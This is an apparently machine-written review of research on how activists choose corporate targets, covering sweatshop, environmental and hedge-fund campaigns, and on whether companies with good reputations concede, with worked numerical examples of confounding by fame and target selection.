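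### Whether the insurance and liability findings conflict

King and McDonnell's boycott study is about which companies activists target, whereas the studies of lawsuits, recalls and scandals are about how much these events harm a company. A good reputation could make a campaign more likely but less harmful, and a company deciding whether to build a good reputation would have to consider both effects.

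Suppose a company with no particular reputation has a 10 percent chance of facing a campaign each year, and a campaign would cost it 2 percent of its value. Its expected annual loss is 0.2 percent. If a good reputation raises the chance to 15 percent but cuts the damage to 1.2 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.18 percent, and the company is slightly better off. If the reputation raises the chance to 20 percent instead, the expected loss is 0.24 percent, and the company is worse off. King's finding that better-regarded companies drew more coverage but lost less at first suggests that a good reputation can both attract campaigns and reduce their damage.

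This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because Godfrey also expects goodwill to make people less willing to boycott a company in the first place. But that prediction is about companies that have done something wrong, whereas King and McDonnell compared boycotted companies with companies in general. A fairer test would compare companies that had committed similar wrongs, such as spills of about the same size, to see whether activists were less likely to target the better-regarded ones.

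Godfrey's theory may also describe the public better than activists. It assumes that people punish a company according to how guilty they think it is, but an activist who mainly wants publicity doesn't need to think a company especially guilty. Even so, a campaign will achieve less if the public is inclined to excuse the company, and activists who foresee this have a reason to choose another target.

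Minor tried to measure both the chance of a bad event and the damage from one in a working paper that separates CSR "contributions", such as donations, from CSR "investments". Companies that made large contributions lost value on average when a bad event occurred, possibly because the contributions seemed disingenuous. They also had such events more often, while companies with high CSR investment had them less often. Minor attributes the difference to moral hazard among managers, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost, as when fully insured drivers park carelessly. The kind of CSR may therefore matter as much as the amount, although a mishap that a company brings on itself differs from a campaign that activists start.

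### Lapses inside and outside the promise

The difference between chance and damage can't explain why Rhee and Haunschild disagree with Godfrey and colleagues, since both studies measured damage. Their findings are best reconciled if goodwill helps a company when its lapse is unrelated to what it promised, and hurts when the lapse is related. Harrow, the invented supermarket chain that advertises its care for farm animals, could hope for some forgiveness if a broken freezer made its customers ill, but much less if someone filmed cruelty at one of its suppliers.

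The condition follows from Godfrey's argument. Goodwill protects a company only as long as people believe its good deeds were sincere. A broken freezer gives nobody a reason to doubt that Harrow cares about animals, so its record still counts in its favour. Cruelty at a supplier does raise that doubt, and once people decide the advertising was insincere, they hold it against the company too. Godfrey also warns that people may regard philanthropy as hypocrisy when it contradicts a company's other conduct.

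Janney and Gove provide the clearest support because they found both effects in a single scandal. The car recalls also fit, since a carmaker with a reputation for quality has in effect promised that its cars will work. The protection that institutional CSR gave companies in legal trouble is consistent too, provided that the trouble was mostly unrelated to their CSR. So are the hypocrisy experiments by Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, in which the company's conduct contradicted its statements.

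Flammer (2013) is the most awkward evidence. It found that the stock market reacted less negatively to news that a company had harmed the environment when the company had a higher level of environmental CSR. The company's record seems to have helped even though the lapse was in exactly the area where it had done well.

There are two possible explanations, but neither accounts for all the results. Investors may have been responding to conduct rather than promises. A company can plausibly call a spill an accident if it has reduced its pollution, but not if it has only talked about pollution. However, highly regarded carmakers had presumably earned their reputations by building good cars, and they still suffered more from their recalls. Investors may also care mainly about future costs, such as fines, and be less bothered than the public by hypocrisy. But Janney and Gove also studied investors,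 and found that they did punish apparent hypocrisy. The condition is therefore better regarded as a tendency than as a law. A direct test would vary the promise, the past conduct and the subject of the lapse separately.

If the condition is roughly right, the breadth of a promise matters a great deal. A carmaker that promises only reliability has made no claim about its wages or political donations, but if a company promises to be good in general, people will see almost any lapse as related to that promise. Rhee and Valdez, in *Contextual Factors Surrounding Reputation Damage with Potential Implications for Reputation Repair*, likewise treat reputation as having several dimensions, which affect both how visible a damaging event is and how well the company seems able to cope with it.

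The condition also suggests that goodwill is less useful against activists than against accidents. A company can't control where its next accident will happen, and it will often be in an area where the company has made no particular promise. Activists choose what to campaign about. If they want to use a company's words against it, they will look for a lapse in an area where it has made promises, as the activists in Yonkers did with Chemical Bank's lending and the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement did with Anthropic's claims about safety.

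## The view that size and fame draw campaigns, whatever the company promises

Chemical Bank and Anthropic both made promises that critics could use against them, but both were also large and well known. According to the visibility view, their size and fame are enough to explain why they came under attack. Activists target big, famous companies, and those companies also make the most promises, so promises and campaigns would occur together even if no activist cared what a company had said.

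The best argument for this view is that activists have much less to explain when their target is famous. Jonah Peretti, then a graduate student at MIT, once asked Nike to print the word "sweatshop" on a pair of its customisable shoes. Nike refused, and Peretti became a face of the movement against sweatshops, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The joke needed no explanation because everybody knew Nike, and it would have failed with an obscure manufacturer. It would have worked just as well if Nike had never claimed to be responsible.

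Size also matters to activists who don't care about publicity. A large clothing company sets prices and deadlines for many suppliers, so a change in its rules affects more workers than the same change at a small rival. Large companies also have press offices, charitable foundations and many customers to please, so they announce more good works. Size could therefore cause both their promises and the campaigns against them.

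The liability view predicts that a famous company would face fewer campaigns if it kept quiet about its responsibilities, and that an obscure company would face more if it made loud promises. The visibility view predicts no change in either case. Most of the evidence is about famous companies that talk a lot about their responsibilities, and the two views are hardest to tell apart for these companies.

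### Sweatshop campaigns against clothing companies

In *Shaming the Corporation* (2014), the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child followed 151 large US clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, when activists were exposing conditions in the factories that supplied the industry. These companies suit the question because their conduct varied less than the attention they received. Bartley says in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) that critics could credibly have accused nearly all the large companies of benefiting from sweatshops, but activists singled out only a few.

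The sportswear maker Tultex was one of the companies that activists ignored. It bought from a dark, cramped factory in Aguascalientes, Mexico, where wages and hours were much like those at a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne, a company activists scrutinised over its suppliers in Central America. Tultex spent little on its brands' image and was not highly regarded in the business world.

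Bartley and Child identified the campaigns from 1,467 articles in two trade journals, *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*. They counted protests, leafleting, human rights lawsuits and pickets in support of unions, but not ordinary disputes between US unions and employers. Activists targeted 40 of the 151 companies, 24 of them in more than one year. Bartley and Child then modelled which companies became targets each year.

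Larger companies were more likely to become targets in every version of the model. Companies that the magazine *Advertising Age* listed for especially large or successful advertising campaigns had more than twice the odds of being targeted that other companies had. Companies that scored above their industry's average in Fortune's Most Admired Companies ranking had nearly 2.5 times the odds. Activists were also more likely to target companies they had targeted before.

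Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds less than doubles the chance. For a company with a 10 percent chance of becoming a target in a given year, doubling the odds would raise the chance to about 18 percent, and multiplying them by 2.5 would raise it to about 22 percent. Both increases together would raise it to about 36 percent.

Branded marketers, which design and advertise products but own no factories, initially appeared to have nearly 20 times general retailers' odds of being targeted. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Bartley and Child controlled for advertising and reputation. They suspect that branded marketers put more pressure on their suppliers than other companies did. If so, the companies' conduct explains part of the gap.

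Bartley and Child measured a company's links to social responsibility by whether it had a charitable foundation and whether it belonged to the Domini 400, a stock index of companies that the rating firm KLD judged to have good social and environmental records. Neither measure made a statistically significant difference after they controlled for size, advertising and reputation.

They also scored combinations of traits among 120 companies with enough data, from 0 to 1, according to how consistently companies with each combination became major targets. Companies that were large, advertised heavily, had a good reputation, belonged to the index and had a foundation scored 0.93. Bartley describes companies with size, a prominent brand and a good reputation as "nearly guaranteed to be a target". Activists almost never made major targets of companies that were not large and had no leading brand,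 good reputation or foundation. Tropical Sportswear, for example, escaped even though it was among the first to buy from the Dominican Republic.

Companies most often became major targets when they combined large size, heavy advertising, a good reputation and a place in the index. This could mean that recognition for responsibility matters once a company is prominent. But if most large, admired and heavily advertised companies were in the index anyway, the same combination would have appeared even if being listed had no effect.

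Another combination suggests that advertising was more important. Activists tended to leave alone a few large companies that had a good reputation and a place in the index but did not advertise heavily. Bartley and Child suggest that links to social responsibility may sometimes offset the risk that comes with size, which would support the insurance view. But these companies differed from the most common kind of major target only in their advertising, so a simpler explanation is that the public didn't know them well enough. The combination was too rare to support either conclusion with much confidence.

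Bartley's own explanation is that "naming and shaming depends on companies' being 'shamable'". He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that a company makes a poor target if it is little known, has no great reputation in business and hasn't promised to make the world a better place. The study supports the first two conditions, but it didn't measure promises, and its two closest measures made no clear difference.

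The study therefore supports the liability view on reputation but not on promises. Fortune's ranking predicted campaigns even after Bartley and Child controlled for size and advertising, and it measures more than fame because the public doesn't vote in it. The result on social responsibility is weaker evidence against the liability view than it seems, because a company can have a foundation without promising anything about its factories. The study also had only 40 targets, so it could have missed a modest effect.

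Some activists clearly did look for hypocrisy. One told Bartley and Child that "hypocrites are far more interesting than mere wrongdoers". When unions were trying to organise a Guatemalan factory owned by the shirtmaker Phillips-Van Heusen, the chief executive's seat on the board of Human Rights Watch helped their campaign. But hypocrisy can influence how activists run a campaign, or decide a few of their targets, without explaining which companies draw campaigns across an industry.

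### Environmental campaigns and everyday criticism

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) examines 552 environmental campaigns against 273 US companies between 1988 and 2003. It covers a wider range of industries than Bartley and Child's work on sweatshop campaigns. According to Breitinger and Bonardi's (2016) summary in *Private Politics Daily*, activists were less likely to target smaller, less visible companies and more likely to target those in polluting industries.

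Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists should prefer companies that are short of cash. A company with plenty of cash can pay for lawyers and publicity staff, which makes it harder to harm. Size and wealth would then have opposite effects, and the ideal target would be a household name in financial difficulty. Others think financial success attracts the press and therefore activists.

Conduct matters too, as the result on pollution shows. Breitinger and Bonardi cite a study by Rehbein, Waddock and Graves (2004) of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment at 600 US companies in the 1990s, in which companies with worse social performance received more resolutions. Ignoring fame could lead a study to overestimate the liability effect, but ignoring conduct could lead it to underestimate the effect if companies that promise more also behave somewhat better.

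Breitinger and Bonardi studied criticism of 451 multinationals on the internet and in the media between 2006 and 2009. Posting criticism takes far less effort than running a campaign, so activists don't have to save it for the most rewarding targets. Most of the criticism still went to large, visible companies in consumer industries such as food and clothing, or in controversial ones such as tobacco and mining. These companies tended to come from countries with high living standards, whereas one would expect more criticism of companies from countries with weak institutions if activists were simply watching for bad behaviour. Activists seem to favour prominent targets even when criticism takes little effort, although a database of media criticism will also miss complaints about companies that the media ignore.

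Press coverage measures fame more directly than company size does. *Under the spotlight* (2024) reports that shareholder activists between 2000 and 2014 tended to target companies that had recently received a lot of business coverage, especially negative coverage. This supports the view that visibility draws campaigns, but it also shows why fame is a crude explanation. A company in the news for an accounting scandal offers activists a different opportunity than an equally visible company in the news for a popular product.

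If activists choose famous companies for the publicity, fame should matter most for the tactics that depend on it. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2016) found in *Through the mud or in the boardroom* that protests and boycotts attract much more media attention than lawsuits and shareholder votes, which seem to work by making investors think a company is risky. But when Bartley and Child separated the sweatshop campaigns that involved lawsuits from those that didn't, size had much the same effect in both. Activists may therefore value large companies for their power over suppliers as well as their fame. However, the lawsuits were often part of a publicity campaign. The activists who sued several companies over the treatment of immigrant workers on the Pacific island of Saipan planned a public campaign against The Gap at the same time.

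The age of the activist group may also matter. In *NGO Activism*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026) studied 2,500 campaigns against US companies and found that those timed for the annual shareholder meeting brought a lot of visibility but little immediate influence. Campaigns that began before the meeting did more to help shareholder proposals succeed and to improve companies' conduct. They argue that groups shift from campaigning at the meeting to campaigning before it as they become established. New groups, which still need to become known, may therefore have the most reason to choose a famous target.

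### A company's record with activists

Activists also distinguish among large companies. *Taking Aim*, by McDonnell and colleagues, tries to reconcile two theories by arguing that the most receptive and the most resistant large companies face the most campaigns. In one theory, activists return to companies that have given way before because those companies are easy to beat. In the other, they prefer companies that never give way, because a stubborn opponent makes people angry enough to join a campaign. Companies in the middle would draw fewer campaigns because they are harder to beat than the first group and provoke less anger than the second.

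A study that tests only for a straight-line relationship could miss this pattern. Suppose activists target 6 percent of highly resistant companies each year, 2 percent of neutral ones and 6 percent of highly receptive ones. If the resistant and receptive groups are the same size, a straight line fitted to the data will be flat, and a researcher might conclude that a company's record makes no difference.

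The pattern is evidence against the pure visibility view, in which only size and fame matter, but it doesn't establish that promises matter. Companies that make many promises may also be more likely to have given in to activists before, so activists could be responding to that record rather than to the promises. To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar records but different promises.

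In *Socially oriented shareholder activism targets*, Acharya, Gras and Krause (2022) also studied signs of how a company might respond, in their case to shareholder proposals on social issues. They expected activists to judge from a company's social performance how receptive it is and how much it needs to comply. In eight years of data on 992 US companies, a company's treatment of its trading partners and its treatment of society at large each had a separate effect on its chance of receiving a proposal. This is further evidence that activists look beyond size, but it concerns companies' conduct rather than their promises.

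### Attackers with no social cause

Activist hedge funds buy shares in a company and press its managers to increase returns to shareholders, often by cutting costs. They have no interest in exposing hypocrisy, yet they too are more likely to target companies known for social responsibility. DesJardine, Marti and Durand (2020) studied US campaigns from 2000 to 2016 in *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms*. According to Institutional Investor's *Activist Hedge Funds Can Smell Greenwashing, Study Finds*, a company's chance of becoming a target rose from 3 to 5 percent if its corporate social responsibility (CSR) score was two standard deviations above average. Such a score would put it in roughly the top 2 percent if the scores followed a bell curve.

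DesJardine and colleagues argue that hedge funds see CSR as a sign of waste. A company that spends freely on social causes may also be overspending elsewhere, so a fund can expect to profit from making it stop. One fund manager told the researchers that "cutting the fat" is a classic strategy. The link between CSR and being targeted by hedge funds was stronger when a company was vague about its finances, and weaker in industries where CSR was common.

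Marti, one of the three researchers, uses the French food company Danone as an example in the Rotterdam School of Management's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR*. In 2018 Danone became the world's largest B Corporation, a label for companies that balance profit with a social purpose. In March 2021, under pressure from two activist hedge funds, it removed the chief executive who had led that effort.

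This supports the liability view's broad claim that CSR can attract attacks, but not its usual explanation that attackers are punishing companies for broken promises. If anything, the funds objected to Danone keeping its promise. A link between CSR and attacks is therefore not enough to show that attackers care about hypocrisy, or that campaigners who want companies to do more good choose targets the way hedge funds do. Only someone who wants the money spent differently would see a generous budget for social causes as wasteful.

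The visibility view can't easily explain the result either. If general fame draws campaigns, there is no reason for companies with the same CSR score to be attacked more in an industry where CSR is rare. Someone could reply that these companies are more visible because they stand out from their competitors. But then their visibility would come partly from their social commitments, and the two views would no longer be clearly different.

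### How fame could make harmless promises look dangerous

An invented example shows how strongly fame can mislead a researcher. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, of which 200 are famous. Each year activists attack 10 percent of the famous companies and 1 percent of the others, regardless of what the companies claim. Eighty percent of the famous companies make prosocial claims, compared with 20 percent of the others.

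| Group | Companies | Attacks in an average year | Share attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Famous, makes claims | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Famous, makes no claims | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Not famous, makes claims | 160 | 1.6 | 1% |
| Not famous, makes no claims | 640 | 6.4 | 1% |
| All that make claims | 320 | 17.6 | 5.5% |
| All that make no claims | 680 | 10.4 | 1.5% |

Companies that make claims about their conduct face more than three and a half times the risk of an activist campaign faced by those that don't, although the claims have no effect on that risk. Half of the companies that make claims are famous, compared with only 6 percent of those that make none. A researcher who compared famous companies only with each other, and did the same for the rest, would find the same risk with or without claims.

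Nobody can measure fame perfectly, so controlling for it may remove only part of the problem. Suppose a researcher uses total assets as a stand-in for fame and correctly sorts 80 percent of the famous companies and 80 percent of the obscure ones, whether or not they made claims. The group classified as famous would contain 160 companies that really are famous and 160 that aren't. Activists would attack 8.2 percent of the companies in that group that made claims and 2.8 percent of those that didn't. In the group classified as obscure, the figures would be 2.8 and 1.1 percent. Claims would still appear to raise the risk of attack in both groups, even though the researcher had controlled for size.

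The earlier draft of *Keeping up Appearances* is open to this objection because its controls for assets and other press releases probably capture only part of a company's fame.

### Promises that follow campaigns, and campaigns that newspapers miss

Campaigns may also lead companies to make promises, as the extra press releases about good works after boycotts suggest. McDonnell and King cite research on Walmart, which donated to communities after people protested against its new stores. They note that a press release is quick to issue and lets a company repair its image without mentioning its critics. A researcher who counted Walmart's good works over a whole year could mistake its response to the protests for a cause of them.

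Bartley and Child expect the same problem in later data on sweatshops. Few clothing companies had extensive CSR programmes in the 1990s, but more adopted them in the 2000s, partly because of the campaigns. A study of the 2000s would probably find that companies with more CSR faced more pressure, mainly because the pressure had led them to adopt it.

Attacks can also lead companies to say less. According to the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush*, campaigns against greenwashing more often target large or well-known companies, which may then go quiet about their environmental work. If they do, counting claims only after the campaign would underestimate how much they were saying when activists chose them. Hedge fund campaigns create a similar problem, because the targeted companies' CSR performance tends to fall afterwards. Researchers therefore need to count claims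 made before a campaign, preferably before the company's first.

Newspapers prefer stories about famous companies, which is another source of error. Bartley and Child compared coverage in nine newspapers, including the *New York Times*, with their own trade-journal data and found that the newspapers had reported on only a quarter of the companies that activists were targeting in 1994, and only half in 1996. The boycott data that King and McDonnell used could have similar gaps.

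Those gaps could create a false link between claims and attacks even if activists had no preference for famous companies. In the invented example, suppose that activists attack 5 percent of all companies, famous or not, and that newspapers report 80 percent of the attacks on famous companies but 20 percent of those on other companies. A researcher who relied on newspapers would find attacks on 2.5 percent of the companies that made claims and 1.2 percent of those that didn't. Activists would also appear to attack famous companies four times as often as others, so this bias exaggerates the evidence for the visibility view too.

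### Studies that could separate the two views

The most practical improvement would be to combine the strengths of the existing studies. Bartley and Child had the better record of campaigns, included companies that activists ignored, and controlled for advertising as well as size, while McDonnell and King measured promises better, by counting press releases. A researcher could count each clothing company's statements about working conditions before the first campaign against it, then use trade journals to see which companies activists targeted. The comparison would be fairest between companies with similar factories, advertising and press coverage.

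Researchers could also follow the same company before and after it makes a major promise. Fame usually changes slowly, so a sudden increase in campaigns after the promise would be hard to attribute to fame. But companies choose when to make promises, and may make them because they expect trouble. A big announcement can also make the company more famous.

Researchers could avoid the problem of timing by studying the effects of a law. Suppose a government required companies with revenue above $100 million to publish a statement on working conditions in their supply chains. Companies with revenue of $101 million and $99 million should be about equally famous, so activists would have little reason to treat them differently except for the statements. But people may expect less of a company that was forced to make a statement than of one that volunteered it.

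Researchers could also describe pairs of invented companies to experienced campaigners, randomly varying each company's size, fame, conduct and promises, and ask which one they would target. This would separate the effect of fame from that of promises, although campaigners might choose differently when their own money and reputations were at stake.

The studies of real campaigns by King and McDonnell, Bartley and Child, and Lenox and Eesley all rely on differences that arose without any such experiment or legal cutoff. Together they are good evidence that activists prefer large and visible companies. There is reasonable evidence that a good reputation adds to the risk, since Bartley and Child found this effect after controlling for size and advertising. The evidence that promises add still more is weaker because it depends mainly on newspaper data and an incomplete measure of fame.

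## Whether companies with good reputations give way more readily

Researchers know much less about whether companies give way to activists than about how activists choose which companies to target. A good reputation could make a company more or less likely to give way. The company has more to lose from a long fight, so it might settle early, but it may also be better able to hold out because the public is readier to excuse it. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, add that leading companies have often done well under the existing rules, which gives them a reason to resist people who want to change them.

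### What made boycotted companies concede

King (2008) used newspaper reports of US boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to find out why about a quarter of the targets gave in and the rest didn't. Boycotts were more likely to succeed if they attracted a lot of media attention, especially when earlier attacks had damaged the company's reputation. Falling sales seem to have mattered too.

Admired companies have a reason to concede, because boycotts against them attract more media coverage. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes King's later analysis of 133 boycotts against 177 companies. Boycotts of highly ranked companies received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, and six times as much as boycotts of companies in the middle of the ranking. A target's share price fell by an average of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. If each day had the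 same effect, an unranked company with two days of coverage would lose about 1.4 percent, and an admired company with nine days would lose about 6.3 percent.

King concluded that a company with a high reputation is "better off conceding early". This is advice, not a finding that such companies do so. By 2017 so many groups were calling boycotts that the public could not pay attention to any of them for long, and King now told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that targets might do better to wait.

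If admired companies do concede more, the reason may be that they attract more media coverage. In that case, comparing admired and ordinary companies with equal amounts of coverage would remove the main way a good reputation puts pressure on a company. The comparison could then show no difference, even though admired companies give way more often overall.

### A falling reputation and a high one

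King's result on earlier damage concerns a fall in reputation, which is different from a low reputation. Suppose raters score companies out of ten, and Company C drops from 8 to 7 while Company D stays at 5. If a fall makes companies give way, C is more likely than D to concede, despite its higher score. The reverse is true if a low reputation makes them give way. Kellogg Insight summarises King's earlier research in terms of low reputation, describing companies with weak reputations as the most susceptible because they already feel vulnerable.

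If companies concede because their reputation is falling, a good reputation gives them little reason to concede while it is intact. They would become more likely to concede once it starts to slip, and a campaign that wins nothing may still help the next one. This would fit the view that goodwill works as insurance, since it also seems to protect companies better against a first bad event than against a second.

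Promises could still contribute indirectly. People judge a company harshly when its conduct contradicts its statements, so a company that has promised a lot may lose more of its reputation when critics expose the contradiction, and concede because of that loss. King's result doesn't establish this, because a company's reputation can decline for reasons unrelated to its promises. The decline also may not cause the concession. Serious misconduct damages a company's reputation and makes the activists' demand harder to refuse, so the company might have conceded just as quickly if its reputation hadn't changed.

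### Companies that commit themselves publicly

The best evidence on public commitments comes from McDonnell, King and Soule, who studied whether pressure made 300 large companies more receptive to later demands. Boycotts are a poor measure of receptiveness because the record usually shows only whether a company conceded, not whether it fought back or ignored the boycott. Shareholder proposals leave a fuller record. A company can agree to a proposal, in which case the shareholders withdraw it. It can also refuse but let shareholders vote, or ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot.

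Companies sometimes responded differently to similar proposals. Until 2009 the regulator let companies exclude proposals about assessing environmental risk, and Mead Corporation used this rule to keep one off its ballot in 2001. General Electric allowed a vote on an environmental proposal in 1998, and Gillette agreed to a similar proposal in 2003.

The researchers combined a company's responses in a year into a receptivity score. If shareholders submitted *V* proposals on social issues, and the company agreed to *P* of them and challenged *N*, its score was:

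- (*P*² − *PN*) / *V*² if *P* was larger than *N*
- 0 if they were equal
- (*PN* − *N*²) / *V*² if *N* was larger than *P*

A company that agreed to three out of five proposals, challenged one and put one to a vote would score (9 − 3) / 25 = 0.24. A company that agreed to everything would score 1, and one that challenged everything would score −1. If a company received no proposals in a year, it kept its most recent score.

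A company that lets shareholders vote on every proposal scores 0, which is sensible because a vote rarely forces a company to do anything. Of 1,181 proposals submitted to the 250 largest US companies between 2006 and 2014, only four won a majority, and even a majority almost never binds the board. The top of the scale is a less reliable measure of substantive concessions, because it counts a proposal as a success when the shareholders withdraw it, whether or not the company later does what it agreed to do.

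McDonnell and colleagues then tested two steps. First, companies that face more boycotts and proposals start publishing a report on social responsibility or set up a board committee for it. Second, companies that have done either become more receptive.

| Step | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| One more challenge of either kind, effect on starting a report | 0.151 | 0.080 |
| One more challenge of either kind, effect on starting a committee | 0.235 | 0.107 |
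| One more proposal, effect on starting a report | 0.193 | 0.088 |
| One more boycott, effect on starting a committee | 0.502 | 0.215 |
| New report, effect on receptivity | 0.232 | 0.100 |
| New committee, effect on receptivity | 0.261 | 0.131 |
| Either one, effect on receptivity | 0.232 | 0.078 |

The first four estimates are changes in the logarithm of the odds. Each extra challenge in the previous year raised a company's odds of starting a report by about 16 percent and its odds of starting a committee by about 26 percent. An extra boycott raised the odds of a committee by about 65 percent. The estimate for reports is the weakest, since it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that challenges could not make reports less likely. Companies were rarely just doing what shareholders had asked. Activists submitted 194 proposals requesting a report, but a company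 published its first report the following year in only three cases.

For the second step, the researchers paired each company that started a report or committee with one that had been about as likely to do so but didn't. They compared the 121 pairs a year before and a year after the change. The companies that made the change gained 0.232 more than their partners, about half a standard deviation, and after four years the gap was still 0.212.

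Most of that gap opened because the other companies became less receptive. Their scores fell by 0.147 after adjustment for size, press attention and other traits, while the scores of the companies with a new report or committee rose by only about 0.085. A public commitment seems to have done more to keep companies from becoming less receptive to activists than to make them more receptive. Across the whole sample, companies with a report or committee were no more receptive than those without one. That could be because activists had put the most pressure on stubborn companies, which then adopted these measures and became somewhat less so.

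It is also unclear whether the companies behaved any better. Their ratings for social responsibility did not improve relative to those of their partners. McDonnell and colleagues use this to argue that the new report or committee, rather than a general improvement in conduct, made the companies more receptive. They leave open how much such reports and committees help the causes that activists care about.

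Nike is their main example of the whole sequence. Students protested at more than 40 universities that had contracts with the company before it adopted its code of conduct in 1999. Over the next five years, Nike audited its factories more than 600 times and staffed its new responsibility committee with four independent directors. By 2015 it had agreed to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had submitted in twenty years. Audits go well beyond a press release, but the bad conditions they find may go unfixed.

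By 2015 Nike readily gave way to activists and was at the top of its industry in Fortune's ranking. But it had resisted for decades, and the pressure on it had not let up before it changed course. Its readiness to concede may have helped to build its good reputation. Someone who looked only at 2015 might suppose that Nike gave way to protect that reputation.

### Whether admired companies in the same study were more receptive

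McDonnell and colleagues also recorded whether each company appeared in Fortune's ranking. They sorted the yearly observations by receptivity score into resistant (below zero), neutral (zero) and receptive (above zero).

| | Resistant | Neutral | Receptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In Fortune's ranking | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| Boycotts per year | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Social proposals per year | 1.46 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

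The neutral group is hard to interpret because many of its scores probably belong to companies that nobody had ever asked for anything. Nearly every company has a score for every year, but the average company received fewer than one proposal every two years. Companies that fought activists were as likely to be in the ranking as those that agreed with them, and the two groups' ratings for social responsibility didn't differ significantly. This comparison is the most direct available, and it doesn't support the idea that well-regarded companies give way more readily.

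The longer-term models give more support to the idea that companies with good reputations give way more readily. When the researchers followed the matched companies for two to four years, those in Fortune's ranking scored between 0.15 and 0.27 higher on receptivity than the others, after controls for size and press coverage. Over one year the difference was about 0.10 and could easily have been chance. The researchers included the ranking only as a control and recorded whether a company was in it, but not its position. A company near the bottom of its industry's list therefore counts as much as Nike at the top.

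Companies in the ranking also had about 2.6 times the odds of starting a report. They were not clearly more or less likely to start a committee, but only 44 companies in the matched data started one, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. If the contrast is real, admired companies more readily publish a report than change who oversees their conduct. That would fit McDonnell and King's finding that highly reputable companies respond to boycotts with more announcements of good works.

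### Donations after the Sichuan earthquake

An earthquake in China's Sichuan province killed about 70,000 people in May 2008. Angry internet users soon circulated a list of multinationals they thought had donated too little (CKGSB Knowledge, *CSR in China*, 2012). They called these companies "iron roosters", a Chinese expression for misers. In *Dared to Care*, Zhang and Luo (2013) studied how the multinationals responded.

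Companies responded faster if they felt vulnerable or if ideas about business in their home country were consistent with what the campaign demanded. But these two influences had different effects on how much the companies did. A company can therefore give way quickly without giving much, and a study that records only whether a company conceded would count a small, hurried donation the same as a large one.

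Research on Chinese companies after the same earthquake also suggests that vulnerability matters more than a good name. *News Visibility and Corporate Philanthropic Response* reports that companies prominent in the news were more likely to donate and gave more, and that this tendency was stronger for companies with a reputation for irresponsibility or vulnerability. In INSEAD's *Cyber Activists Are Gaining Influence Over Corporations*, Xiaowei Rose Luo describes a study of 613 large listed companies in which online rankings of donations were a major source of pressure. Luo cites property companies as an example of businesses with especially vulnerable images.

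These donations were substantive concessions, because the campaigners wanted money for the relief effort and got it. But they were also fairly easy to make, since nobody blamed the companies for the earthquake and a property company could donate without changing how it built or sold homes. They don't show whether a company with a bad reputation would be as quick to change its main business.

### The demand and the people making it

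Some companies may concede more often because activists ask them for less. McDonald's could switch to paper cups and keep selling the same coffee, but BP could not phase out oil and gas without giving up its main business. If well-regarded companies already behave fairly well, activists will tend to ask them for small changes. These companies will then concede often even if they are no more willing than others to make a given sacrifice.

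Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, studied more than 600 actions by outside groups pressing companies. They argued that the response depends on the combination of group, request and company, so the company's traits alone can't explain it. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that companies have responded more to groups with more money and to requests on issues that the public considers legitimate. If Lenox and Eesley are right that companies short of cash are easier to harm, those companies should also settle more quickly, whatever their reputation.

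Differences in wealth between activist groups make it especially hard to compare companies by reputation. King found that large, established organisations are better at getting press attention, and they may prefer to direct it at famous targets. Admired companies would then face stronger opponents on average, and might give way more often for that reason alone.

Companies were also more likely to respond when a group targeted several of them at once, according to Boston College. King, however, found that the most successful boycotts usually concentrate on one prominent company. One possible explanation is that companies accept a costly change more easily when their competitors have to make it too, while a boycott of a single company has to rely on publicity instead.

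### Concessions in words and in conduct

Newspapers report what a company announces, but they often stop covering the story before anyone can check whether the company followed through. Concession rates based on news reports therefore count promises that companies may not have kept along with substantive concessions.

Walmart's chief executive first responded to campaigners for higher wages in late 2014, telling protesters that the company intended all its workers to eventually earn more than the minimum wage. The following February, Walmart announced base pay of $9 an hour by April 2015 and $10 by early 2016. The activists can claim some credit, but 2014 was an election year and several states had minimum wage measures on the ballot, so Walmart might have had to raise pay anyway.

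Emissions data provide better evidence of changes in conduct, and they show that pressure from investors, at least, can produce such changes. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) used records of individual chemicals at individual plants and found that companies targeted by environmental investors reduced the emissions from their production. Air quality near the plants also improved.

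*The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) cites research that is more directly relevant to promises. Brendel and colleagues studied companies that campaign groups had accused of exaggerating their environmental or social records, and these companies later cut their carbon emissions. An accusation of hypocrisy may therefore lead a company to change its conduct to fit its claims rather than drop them. But some of the companies may already have been planning the cuts, and may have drawn the accusation by advertising them too early.

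### How the choice of targets distorts concession rates

Activists don't choose targets at random, so the companies they attack may be more or less likely to give way than companies in general. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 admired companies and 100 ordinary ones. In each group, half the companies give way to 40 percent of campaigns and the other half to 10 percent, so reputation makes no difference to how readily a company concedes. Activists run 20 campaigns against each group.

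| How activists choose | Admired targets that concede | Ordinary targets that concede |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers of soft and stubborn companies in both groups | 25% | 25% |
| Only soft admired companies, but an equal mix of ordinary ones | 40% | 25% |
| An equal mix of admired companies, but only soft ordinary ones | 25% | 40% |

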